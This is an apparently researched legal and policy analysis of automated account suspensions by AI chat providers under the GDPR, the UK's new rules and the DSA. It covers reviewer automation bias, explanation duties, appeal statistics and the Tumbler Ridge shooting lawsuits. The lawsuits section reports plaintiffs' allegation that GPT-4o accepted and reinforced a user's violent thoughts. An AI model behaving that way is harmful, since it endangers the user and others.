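Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for special category data, for which the contract exception is not enough on its own. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only if the user has explicitly consented to its use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, the provider also needs suitable safeguards.

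If the provider's score rises because a user asked about explosives, and rises further because he mentioned his mosque, an automatic ban would be based partly on data that reveal his religion. Under the CJEU's broad reading of special category data, the same problem could arise whenever the scoring model reads whole conversations, even if nobody meant it to take religion into account. The provider would have to keep passages that reveal such data away from the model or have a person decide. Having a person decide removes the problem under Article 22, but the provider still needs an exception under Article 9 to use the data.

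Article 22(4) does not cover criminal offence data, so it does not apply to a label such as "suspected weapons planning". Article 10 still restricts the label.

### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK has largely dropped the prohibition. The ICO's draft guidance, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The new rules are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out, so an automatic ban imposed in January 2026 still falls under the old ones.

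Under Article 22A, anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22C allows solely automated decisions if the company tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the invented provider relies on legitimate interests and offers these safeguards, it may suspend Ines automatically in Leeds, but it would need an exception to do so in Lyon.

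Companies have less freedom to automate decisions when sensitive data are involved, as Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* also notes. Article 22B then allows an automated decision only if the person has explicitly consented to the company using all the data behind it, or if the decision meets the substantial public interest test and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Article 22B also bans automated decisions that rely on recognised legitimate interests, such as preventing crime.

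| What the automatic suspension relies on | User in Lyon | User in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and legitimate interests | Only under an exception in Article 22(2) | Allowed with safeguards |
| Partly sensitive data | An exception, plus explicit consent or a law of substantial public interest | Explicit consent for all the data, or contract or law plus substantial public interest |
| Recognised legitimate interests | This basis does not exist | Not allowed |

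How many suspensions a chat assistant's provider can automate in the UK depends largely on what counts as sensitive data. If the ICO keeps its view that an unintended inference usually doesn't count, the provider can automate many of them. If UK courts follow the CJEU, Article 22B will apply to many scores built from ordinary conversations. The provider should not rely on the crime prevention basis in any process that can end in an automatic ban. It could reserve that basis for cases that staff handle from start to finish.

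Parliament has already legislated, but the ICO's guidance is not yet final. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft of 31 March, on which the regulator consulted until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The ICO plans to withdraw its older guidance once it has finalised the new text, which will also inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Article 22D also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. A provider should therefore check for newer texts before it finalises its UK design.

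### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU data laws. It wanted to replace the user's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may take them. It also wanted the contract exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A company could then rely on the exception even if its staff could make the decision themselves.

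The Commission justified its proposal on grounds of legal certainty. If the possibility of human review defeats the contract exception, the exception hardly ever applies, because a person could make almost any decision given enough time. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus* that Article 22 is one of the GDPR's main protections against harmful automated decisions and that the proposal would weaken it.

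At first the member states seemed to agree with EDRi, whose *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change from the Council's first compromise text. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is retreating from simplifying the GDPR and has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Applied to Article 22, the complaint would be that companies must pay people to repeat decisions that software makes equally well. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found industry unhappy that the EU's deregulation drive is too slow and digital rights groups unhappy that it goes too far.

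Part of the change then returned in two Council drafts. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, again refers to the user's right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its recital 38 keeps the looser contract test. The draft mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also keeps it. Both recitals allow a company to automate a decision that a person could also take, but require it to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. Both drafts keep the stricter rule for sensitive data. The May draft also states that the Commission's planned exception for sensitive data in AI systems does not cover data collected through users' prompts, so the exception would be of little help to a chat assistant that scores conversations.

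The member states agreed their mandate on 21 October. White's summary of it does not mention automated decisions. The late changes that Rijo (2026) describes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* concerned trade secrets and the burden on small companies, so the June wording of Article 22 may well have survived. Readers can check this in the mandate itself, Council document 14756/26.

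The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft report from two of its committees largely preserves an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only after Parliament adopts its position. EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely.

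Even under the Commission's version, the hypothetical provider would still face its main problem, which is showing that banning Ines is necessary for a contract whose purpose is to give her answers. It would no longer have to explain why staff could not decide on the ban, but it should still plan for human review.

### What a reviewer needs

Under the EU regulators' guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Freeths advises companies to check whether their reviews are meaningful in practice or whether the process is effectively automated from end to end. For the invented provider, this means the following:

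- **Information.** The reviewer sees the flagged requests with enough of the surrounding conversation, any explanation from the user, and the measured precision of the score. A number and a "suspend" button are not enough.
- **Time.** The provider sets no quota that forces the reviewer to accept most flags unread. The reviewer can put a case aside and ask the user a question.
- **Competence.** Someone who understands security work judges Ines's keystroke program, and someone who knows medicine judges a nurse's question about doses. The reviewer also reads the user's language well.
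- **Authority.** The reviewer can clear an account without a manager's approval and doesn't have to justify clearing it at greater length than banning it.
- **A record.** The provider logs each decision with a short reason, and counts how often each reviewer overturns flags.

The overturn rate is hard to interpret unless the provider compares it with the precision of the flags. If precision is 7.5%, a team that clears only five of every 100 flagged accounts is almost certainly deferring to the flags. If a better filter reached 95% precision, clearing five would be about right. The provider needs an independent estimate of precision, such as one from the blind sample of flagged accounts described earlier.

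A provider can also test reviewers directly by adding invented cases to the queue. If it plants 200 harmless accounts with high scores and reviewers ban 120 of them, their involvement is hard to call meaningful, even if the log shows that they spent ten minutes on every case. The test should also include misused accounts with low scores, because a team that clears everyone would pass a test made up only of harmless accounts.

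### Experiments on deference to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against better evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

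Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were correct in 82% of cases when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct in 80% and 20% of cases, respectively. A misuse reviewer reads chats rather than X-rays, but similarly has to judge an uncertain case beside a score that appears certain.

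*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports contrary evidence from three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because their experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

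These results are consistent with the finding that people follow bad advice, and suggest that a human adviser can have the same effect. If a second reviewer sees the first reviewer's verdict, the provider may not get a second independent judgement, even though both reviewers sign off.

The order in which reviewers see the material seems to matter. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's recommendation, such as having them decide for themselves first. Participants who used these methods followed wrong recommendations less often than those who received the recommendation with an explanation, but they liked the methods less. The provider could hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision, and should expect some complaints from its staff.

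Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies, Green argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect, and that requiring it makes flawed tools look acceptable and shifts blame to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A private provider could do the same by running the planted-case test before launch. If reviewers fail it even with good information and enough time, adding more reviewers won't solve the problem, and the provider should use a milder measure than a ban.

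### Foodinho's missing safeguards

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, automated decisions about its riders without giving them a way to reach a person. It gave each rider an "excellence" score based partly on feedback from customers and businesses. Riders with high scores could book shifts earlier, so those with low scores found less work.

In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million, partly for violating Article 22(3). The company had no proper procedure for riders to obtain human intervention, express their views or contest a decision. Article 22(3) applies to companies that rely on the contract or consent exception, so a provider that qualifies for one of these can still be fined if it lacks such a procedure.

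In October 2022 a Foodinho rider died in a road accident while working in Florence. The company then sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The authority opened a new investigation, found that the system for scoring riders and assigning orders still lacked the safeguards, and fined the company €5 million in November 2024. The failings affected more than 35,000 riders.

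Unlike most users of a chat assistant, the riders depended on the app for income. But a reviewer would have needed only one more fact to stop the message in Florence, and the system had no place to record it. Ines's contract with her client is a similar fact, and even a careful reviewer may never learn of it unless the provider asks her about the requests before the decision.

### How many hours review takes

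Suppose an average review takes ten minutes, and a full-time reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on cases, or 390 hours over three months. The threshold largely determines how many reviewers the hypothetical provider needs.

| Rule | Accounts to review in three months | Hours | Full-time reviewers | Review time per misuser in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 100,890 | 16,815 | about 43 | 18.7 hours |
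| Two flags, one error in ten repeats | 10,809 | about 1,800 | about 5 | 2.2 hours |
| Two flags, independent errors | 1,810 | about 300 | 1 | 22 minutes |

Ten minutes is enough to read Ines's three requests, but probably not to ask her for a contract and check it. If reviews averaged 30 minutes, every figure for hours and staff would triple, and the one-flag rule would need about 130 reviewers. The provider could instead have reviewers spend two minutes on obvious mistakes and an hour on hard cases, as long as the reviewers themselves decide which cases are obvious.

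A long queue of mostly harmless accounts may also make reviewers worse at recognising misuse. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

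If the same miss rates applied to misuse reviews, reviewers would miss 270 of the 900 misusers in the one-flag queue, where about one account in a hundred is misused, and catch 630. The two-flag queue with repeated errors contains only 810 misusers, but reviewers would catch about 680 of them, more than in the larger queue and with about a ninth of the work. The exact figures won't transfer from X-ray images to conversations, but the provider could measure its own reviewers' miss rate with planted cases.

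### Suspending first and reviewing soon after

When even a short wait would be dangerous, a provider might let the system suspend an account at once and have a person review the suspension within hours. The Amsterdam court held in Danny Mekić's case against X that later review does not turn the original restriction into a human decision. In the EU, a suspension with a significant effect therefore needs an exception from the start. In the UK, prompt review can serve as one of the safeguards.

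Slow review also does more harm when precision is low. Under the two-flag rule with repeated errors, the system would suspend 9,999 harmless users in three months. If reviewers took 48 hours for each, these users would lose about 20,000 days of access in total, compared with about 1,700 if reviewers took four hours.

A provider that can afford human review can probably afford to make it fast, because fast review does not necessarily require many more staff. The 10,809 accounts arrive at about five an hour, which take 50 minutes to review, so one reviewer working around the clock could just about keep up. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about six full-time reviewers, compared with five if cases can wait until office hours. The provider would also need some spare capacity, because flags don't arrive evenly and one reviewer is unlikely to know every language and subject.

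Whether to suspend a user before human review should depend on what happens during the wait. If someone is using a stolen key to send thousands of attack requests a minute, suspending first is sensible, and the contract exception is strongest because the suspension protects the key's owner. Ines's three requests came over several weeks, so a reviewer could look at them before anyone suspends her. Some cases fall in between, such as a user asking for the last missing step of a working attack. The system can withhold that one answer until a reviewer has looked at it.

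If the provider suspends an account before review, the suspension should end automatically after a fixed time, such as 24 hours, unless a reviewer has confirmed it. Otherwise a backlog could keep harmless users locked out without hurting the provider. An automatic end could let a dangerous user back in, so the provider should review the most serious categories first, and could keep only the dangerous feature blocked if the deadline passes. It should also show reviewers the user's requests before telling them that the account is suspended, since they may be reluctant to reverse a suspension already in place.

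## Explaining a score and hearing an appeal

A reviewer can consider Ines's contract with her client only if Ines mentions it, and she will probably mention it only if she knows what the provider suspects. But an explanation that helps an innocent user respond to a suspicion could also help a fraudster avoid suspicion later. The GDPR gives users several rights to information, and recent rulings limit how much a company may withhold.

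### What a user can demand

Before the system flags anyone, Articles 13 and 14 require the provider to tell users why it scores them, on what legal basis, how long it keeps the data and who receives it. If the provider makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also give users meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences.

The provider doesn't have to message Ines each time her score changes, because this duty covers the kinds of data it uses, not every value. But wording such as "we may analyse usage to keep our service safe" would be too vague. "We examine your requests from the last 90 days together for signs of fraud, and may suspend your account" is clearer, and a fraudster could have guessed most of it.

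Under Article 15, Ines can ask for a copy of her data, including the score, the flags and the stored excerpts, and the provider normally has a month to answer. It may ask for extra proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. A login will usually be enough, so a suspended user should still be able to log in to make a request. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, consumers it has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export or delete their data.

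Article 16 lets Ines correct factual errors and complete the record with a statement, for example that a client hired her to test its staff. The provider should store this statement next to the flags so the next reviewer sees both. Her disagreement alone does not oblige the provider to change the score.

If the suspension was an automated decision, Ines also has the right to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result. She can hardly use these rights without knowing the reasons for the decision, so the CJEU has connected them to the right of access.

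### The score behind a refused phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more.

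D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It had also sent her a score showing very good credit, the opposite of the result on which the operator had acted. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this information was not enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the judgment refused to act.

CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what D&B should disclose. The expert wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so she could check the result.

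The CJEU, by contrast, held that people subject to an automated decision have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must make clear which of the person's data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

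The equation for a fading score wouldn't be enough to explain Ines's score to her. Even if the provider sent it with every weight included, she wouldn't know which of her requests the filter had flagged. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could accept a simpler explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result.

D&B also had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the one the operator used. This matters for a provider that asks a language model to write its explanations, because the model could give a plausible reason for flagging Ines that isn't why the system flagged her.

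The ruling covers decisions that fall under Article 22(1). If a reviewer really decides to suspend Ines, she can still demand her score and the data behind it, but her right to an explanation of the logic is less certain. The provider would gain little by relying on this difference, because a reviewer who can't explain a suspension in a few sentences probably hasn't really made the decision.

### Hamburg's fine over unexplained refusals

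In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, fined a financial company €492,000 over its answers to several customers who asked why its software had refused them credit cards. According to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the customers had good credit, and the company did not give them adequate information about the refusals.

The fine would have been higher if the company had not cooperated and worked hard to improve its process. The company accepted the penalty. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to clearly explain the main reasons for those decisions. He mentioned AI as a growing area for such cases.

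The authority did not publish the inadequate answers, but an earlier case in Berlin gives a better idea of what makes an explanation inadequate. MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine for violating GDPR* describes how an algorithm rejected an application from a customer with a high, regular income. The bank explained its scoring method only in general terms, so he could not tell what had counted against him. Many ban notices have the same fault, although neither case involved an AI service.

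### Whether detection methods can stay secret

D&B wanted to protect its formula from competitors, while the invented provider wants to protect its detection methods from people who would misuse its service. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A whole scoring model probably qualifies, but it is less clear that a suspension threshold of 0.9 has commercial value of its own.

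The provider may not need to settle that question. The CJEU's reasoning covers information that could harm the rights and freedoms of others, "in particular" trade secrets and other people's data. "In particular" suggests that the list is open, so the provider could argue that the reasoning also covers the rights of people who might receive a phishing email. No court has yet applied the ruling to misuse detection at an AI company.

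Even if the argument works, the provider cannot decide alone what to withhold. The CJEU held that a company must give the information it wants to withhold to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would put trade secrets at risk. Read literally, the judgment would require companies to send authorities a file whenever they withhold a detail. In practice, they will probably have to do so only once a user complains or sues.

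The weighing could come out differently for each piece of information about Ines's suspension.

| Information | Use to Ines | Use to a fraudster | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three requests | She can explain them | Shows which requests the system noticed | Disclose |
| The rule she may have broken | She knows what to answer | Little, because the rules are public | Disclose |
| The score of 0.93 | She can check and challenge it | Some, if he compares many accounts | Disclose on request |
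| The threshold of 0.9 | Little | Shows how far he can go | Withhold, but show the authority |
| Weights and telltale phrases | Little, if she knows which requests counted | Shows what to reword | Withhold, but show the authority |
| Another user's linked account | She can explain the link | Shows how the provider connects accounts | Describe the link without naming the user |

The score is the hardest item to disclose, because a fraudster with 30 accounts could send different requests from each, ask for all 30 scores and work out roughly how the system weighs them. But in the D&B case the CJEU treated the actual credit profile as something CK could obtain, so a provider will struggle to withhold a genuine user's score. The provider can limit the damage by changing its model regularly, and it may refuse access requests that are manifestly excessive.

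The provider should also bring evidence that disclosure does harm. X lost most of its secrecy claims in Danny Mekić's case, so a general reference to security is unlikely to be enough. If hired attackers evaded the provider's monitoring in 80 of 200 attempts after seeing only a vague notice, and in 84 of 200 after seeing a specific one, the difference could easily be chance and would not justify the vague notice.

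The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has an additional exemption that lets a company withhold information from a user to the extent that disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. The exemption could cover the threshold, or even the existence of an investigation into a particular account, but it would not justify giving every user the same uninformative answer.

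### Two notices for the same suspension

The following invented notice would fail the CJEU's test:

> We have suspended your account because we detected activity that violates our usage policies. For security reasons, we cannot give more details. You may submit an appeal.

Ines doesn't learn which requests counted, which rule she may have broken or whether a person was involved, so if she appeals, she has to guess what to defend.

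A better notice might read:

> An automated system suspended your account on 4 March, before anyone had read your requests. It assessed three of them together. On 14 February you asked for a program that records keystrokes without showing an icon. On 25 February you asked for an email in the style of a bank's security team. On 4 March you asked which members of a company's finance staff approve payments. None of these requests would have led to a suspension on its own, but together they resembled preparation for a phishing attack, which is against our rules. The system can be wrong, and it had no information about whether anyone had authorised you to run a security test. If someone did, you can tell us and send a contract or letter with anything confidential blacked out. A member of staff will read your reply and the requests, and will answer with reasons within two working days. You can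 also ask for your data, including your score, and correct mistakes. You may complain to your data protection authority or go to court. You can still download your files.

This notice identifies the data and the procedure, and gives Ines a simple comparison with a different result. The provider can check that comparison by scoring each request separately. If the results are 0.41, 0.12 and 0.18, the comparison is correct. The system did not consider authorisation, so the provider would mislead her if it claimed that a contract would have changed the score. The provider can only invite her to show the contract to a person.

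The notice leaves out the threshold, the weights, the words that the classifier recognised and the fact that the last request took the account over the threshold. A fraudster learns from it that the provider connects requests, and might use a separate account for each one next time. That is a drawback, but the privacy notice has to mention the practice anyway, and careful misusers, such as the person with 29 Claude accounts, already spread their work across accounts.

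Some cases need a shorter notice. If Ines's account were part of a larger network under investigation, naming the requests might warn its other members. The provider could then withhold those details for a fixed time, record why, and send the full explanation afterwards.

### Anthropic's identity checks

Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask some users for an identity document and a selfie. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the new data include facial geometry templates. An Anthropic spokesperson said the requirement affects a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned. The check would give them a way to appeal instead of losing access. The policy changes apply only to consumer accounts (Anthropic, 2026).

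Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a wider use, including for access to certain features and routine integrity checks. Users need a physical, government-issued document. Photocopies and digital driving licences don't count. Persona, an outside verification company, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic remains the controller and promises not to train its models on the data.

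The objection is that users then have to hand over more data to contest a suspicion that may be wrong. Someone who had told the assistant about an illness under a pseudonym would have to connect those conversations to a passport and a face. Facial templates used to identify someone are special category data, so the company needs an exception under Article 9. Explicit consent is the obvious candidate, but a user who would lose the account by refusing may not be consenting freely.

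An identity check also helps with only some suspicions. It can help show that a user is not a banned person who has returned, or that the account belongs to an adult, but not whether Ines's phishing email was for a training exercise. A redacted contract would be better evidence of that and would probably reveal less about her.

Still, an identity check is milder than an immediate ban, and some users would gladly show a passport to keep their account. The invented provider could offer the check as one of several ways to answer a flag, and only where identity is in doubt. It should also delete the images soon after the decision, so that an appeal doesn't leave it holding a larger file on the user than the original flag did.

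### OpenAI's appeals and users' complaints

OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. In its help pages, OpenAI tells users to follow the link in the email that announced the measure. Users who can't open a warning or closure email can use a form, and those who never received one have to contact support. OpenAI asks users appealing a warning or closure to explain why they think it made a mistake.

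It is difficult to appeal an account closure without knowing the reason for it. OpenAI's help pages tell users that the closure notice will give the reason, but the company's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that it "may notify" users with details and reasons, and that it "may reassess" a decision after an appeal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained staff who assess flagged accounts in context, including the surrounding conversation and behaviour over time.

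In November 2026 many users described a different experience. The VPN news site VPNLab collected some of their complaints in *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026). One subscriber, who reportedly belonged to OpenAI's access programme for security specialists, lost an account on 7 November without receiving an email. Another learned that OpenAI had linked the account to one it had banned earlier. This user denied having any other account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later.

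A third user, who had paid for ChatGPT for about four years, reported that an appeal was rejected within minutes and a second, more detailed one in about a minute. "That's too fast for anyone to have read ..." the user wrote. Support then kept referring the user back to the closed appeal.

These reports come from the users themselves, and someone who broke the rules has a motive to deny it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that many of the affected accounts had been used to resell access or share a subscription, although some users said they had done neither. OpenAI had not explained the bans by 8 November, so nobody outside the company could tell how many were mistakes or whether they had a common cause.

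Some earlier bans were wrong. According to 机器之心, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher did some reverse engineering (analyzing finished software to learn how it works). It restored the account 11 days later with an apology, and told the researcher that it had never prohibited reverse engineering. In June, OpenAI's support staff acknowledged in the forum thread *Account Deactivated* that a fault had wrongly closed some accounts. One user in the thread believed the fault had affected them too, but said an automated reply had already rejected their appeal.

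Anthropic's users have complained as well. VPNLab, citing the Russian site Kod.ru, reports that in October Anthropic banned people in Russia and Hong Kong who had used Claude through a VPN, which hides a user's location. The company reportedly called its decisions on their appeals "final". A location ban may well be correct under the company's rules, but a user who was only travelling would need a way to show that they were.

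If the report of a one-minute rejection is accurate, it is hard to see how a person could have considered the evidence. Whether that breaks the GDPR depends on whether software or a person decided on the original ban. If software imposed a significant ban and also rejected the appeal, the user had no human intervention. If a reviewer had properly decided on the ban, Article 22 would not require a second person to hear the appeal, although the user still could not tell whether the decision to ban them came from a reviewer or from software.

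For the ban over a linked account, a useful explanation might be "Your account uses the same payment card as one we closed in May." The user could then reply that the card belongs to a relative. This explanation would not name the relative, and a banned person already knows which card they used.

### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes how many bans it reverses. The first row below comes from its *Platform Security* (2025) and the last from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The figures in between come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, by the campaign site No AI Lockout, which repeats them from Anthropic's report for that period.

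| Period | Bans | Appeals | Share of bans appealed | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3% | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The shares are approximate because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, and the success rate of appeals more than tripled. Its bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations or show how many of the banned accounts were fake ones opened in bulk.

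Anthropic reversed fewer than 0.4% of its bans in that period, but this is not its error rate. If unappealed bans had been wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts by mistake. The real number is probably lower, since innocent users have more reason to appeal than people who run fake accounts in bulk.

Having staff read every appeal is affordable even at Anthropic's scale. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 85 full-time reviewers over six months. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans in the same way would take more than 2,400 reviewers. A company that can't have staff read every case before a ban could still have them read every appeal, though this would not make an automated ban lawful if no exception permitted it.

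Clearer notices would probably lead to more appeals. In the earlier example, the hypothetical provider wrongly banned 9,999 users in three months, and 3% of them appealed. At 30 minutes per appeal, reviewing those 300 appeals would take less than half of one reviewer's time. If clearer notices raised the share to 30%, the provider would need about four reviewers and could restore about 3,000 accounts instead of 300.

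### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

Users in the EU may have further rights under the Digital Services Act, depending on the type of service they use. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information at a user's request, to give reasons when they restrict an account because of the user's content. They must describe the facts, name the law or rule they relied on, disclose any use of automated means and explain how the user can challenge the decision. This duty applies whether or not the decision was automated or had a significant effect, so it can help users who fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

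Online platforms, which also disseminate users' content to the public, have to do more. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide their complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 21, they can take the dispute to a certified body outside the company. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, explains in *How can I dispute a platform decision?* that this costs users little or nothing and that they can still go to court. The body's decision does not bind the platform, and small companies are mostly exempt from both articles.

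ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine does not settle whether its users have these rights. The extra duties the European Commission announced concern systemic risks, and Articles 17, 20 and 21 cover hosting services and platforms. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service". They think the chat function might count as a system related to the search engine. If so, OpenAI would have to include it in its risk assessment, but this would not give a banned user a right to appeal.

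The companies apply the DSA only to parts of their assistants. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai. In its report for 2024, OpenAI listed measures such as disabling a link to a shared conversation or removing a custom version of ChatGPT from its public store. Shared links and the public store are the features that come closest to hosting and publishing. If OpenAI removes a custom version that Ines has published, she has a good argument that all three rights apply.

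Her argument is weaker if the provider bans her over private conversations. Storing them for her to reread resembles hosting, so she could plausibly demand reasons under Article 17. But she could hardly rely on Articles 20 and 21, because nobody else could see the conversations. Oddly, she would have a stronger right of appeal over one deleted public link than over the loss of her whole account.

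Article 12 of the DSA gives users a more modest right, which also applies to search engines. It requires every intermediary to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. On its page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI names an AI chat as the contact point for EU users and adds a US telephone number, but doesn't say whether a person answers it. For moderation decisions and appeals, it refers them to the page where it says it "may notify" them of its reasons, although Article 17, where it applies, requires it to give those reasons.

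## Passing a user's record to the police or other outsiders

A provider can restore an account after a successful appeal, but it can't undo a report to the police. Officers may act within hours, before the provider can correct a mistake. But a provider that doesn't report a real threat may miss a chance to save lives. OpenAI faces that accusation over a mass shooting in Canada.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

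In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's user, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attacks injured another 27 people.

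In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had considered referring the user to the police but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. The user had also opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising repeat offenders did not detect. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public.

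O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the banned account to the police. According to the letter, the work on the new criteria took place "several months ago", so it probably began before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in use by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, but there is no mention of such a review in the letter. A provider can recheck old bans only if it still has the evidence, which is a good reason to keep the flagged conversations in the most serious cases.

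In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Patriquin's *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the first victim's family had already sued in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March. Sagan's *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that seven families sued in a federal court in California in late April. Students and school staff filed 30 more suits in September, and the province sued on 21 September.

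The province wants OpenAI to repay public money spent after the shooting and to change how it handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the lawyer 정 (2026) separates what OpenAI has admitted from what the plaintiffs still have to prove. The table uses the same distinction and adds the second account from O'Leary's letter.

| Issue | What OpenAI admits | What the plaintiffs allege or must still prove |
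|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Its system flagged the account and staff reviewed it | How specific the user's plans were |
| Decision not to report | It banned the account and did not tell the police | The safety team recommended a report and managers overruled it |
| Second account | The user opened one and OpenAI missed it | Whether finding it would have changed anything |
| ChatGPT's replies | No fault | The model GPT-4o accepted and reinforced violent thoughts |
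| Legal responsibility | Altman apologised, which is not an admission of liability | A report would have prevented the killings |

OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. It also wants the American court to send the cases to Canada, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*.

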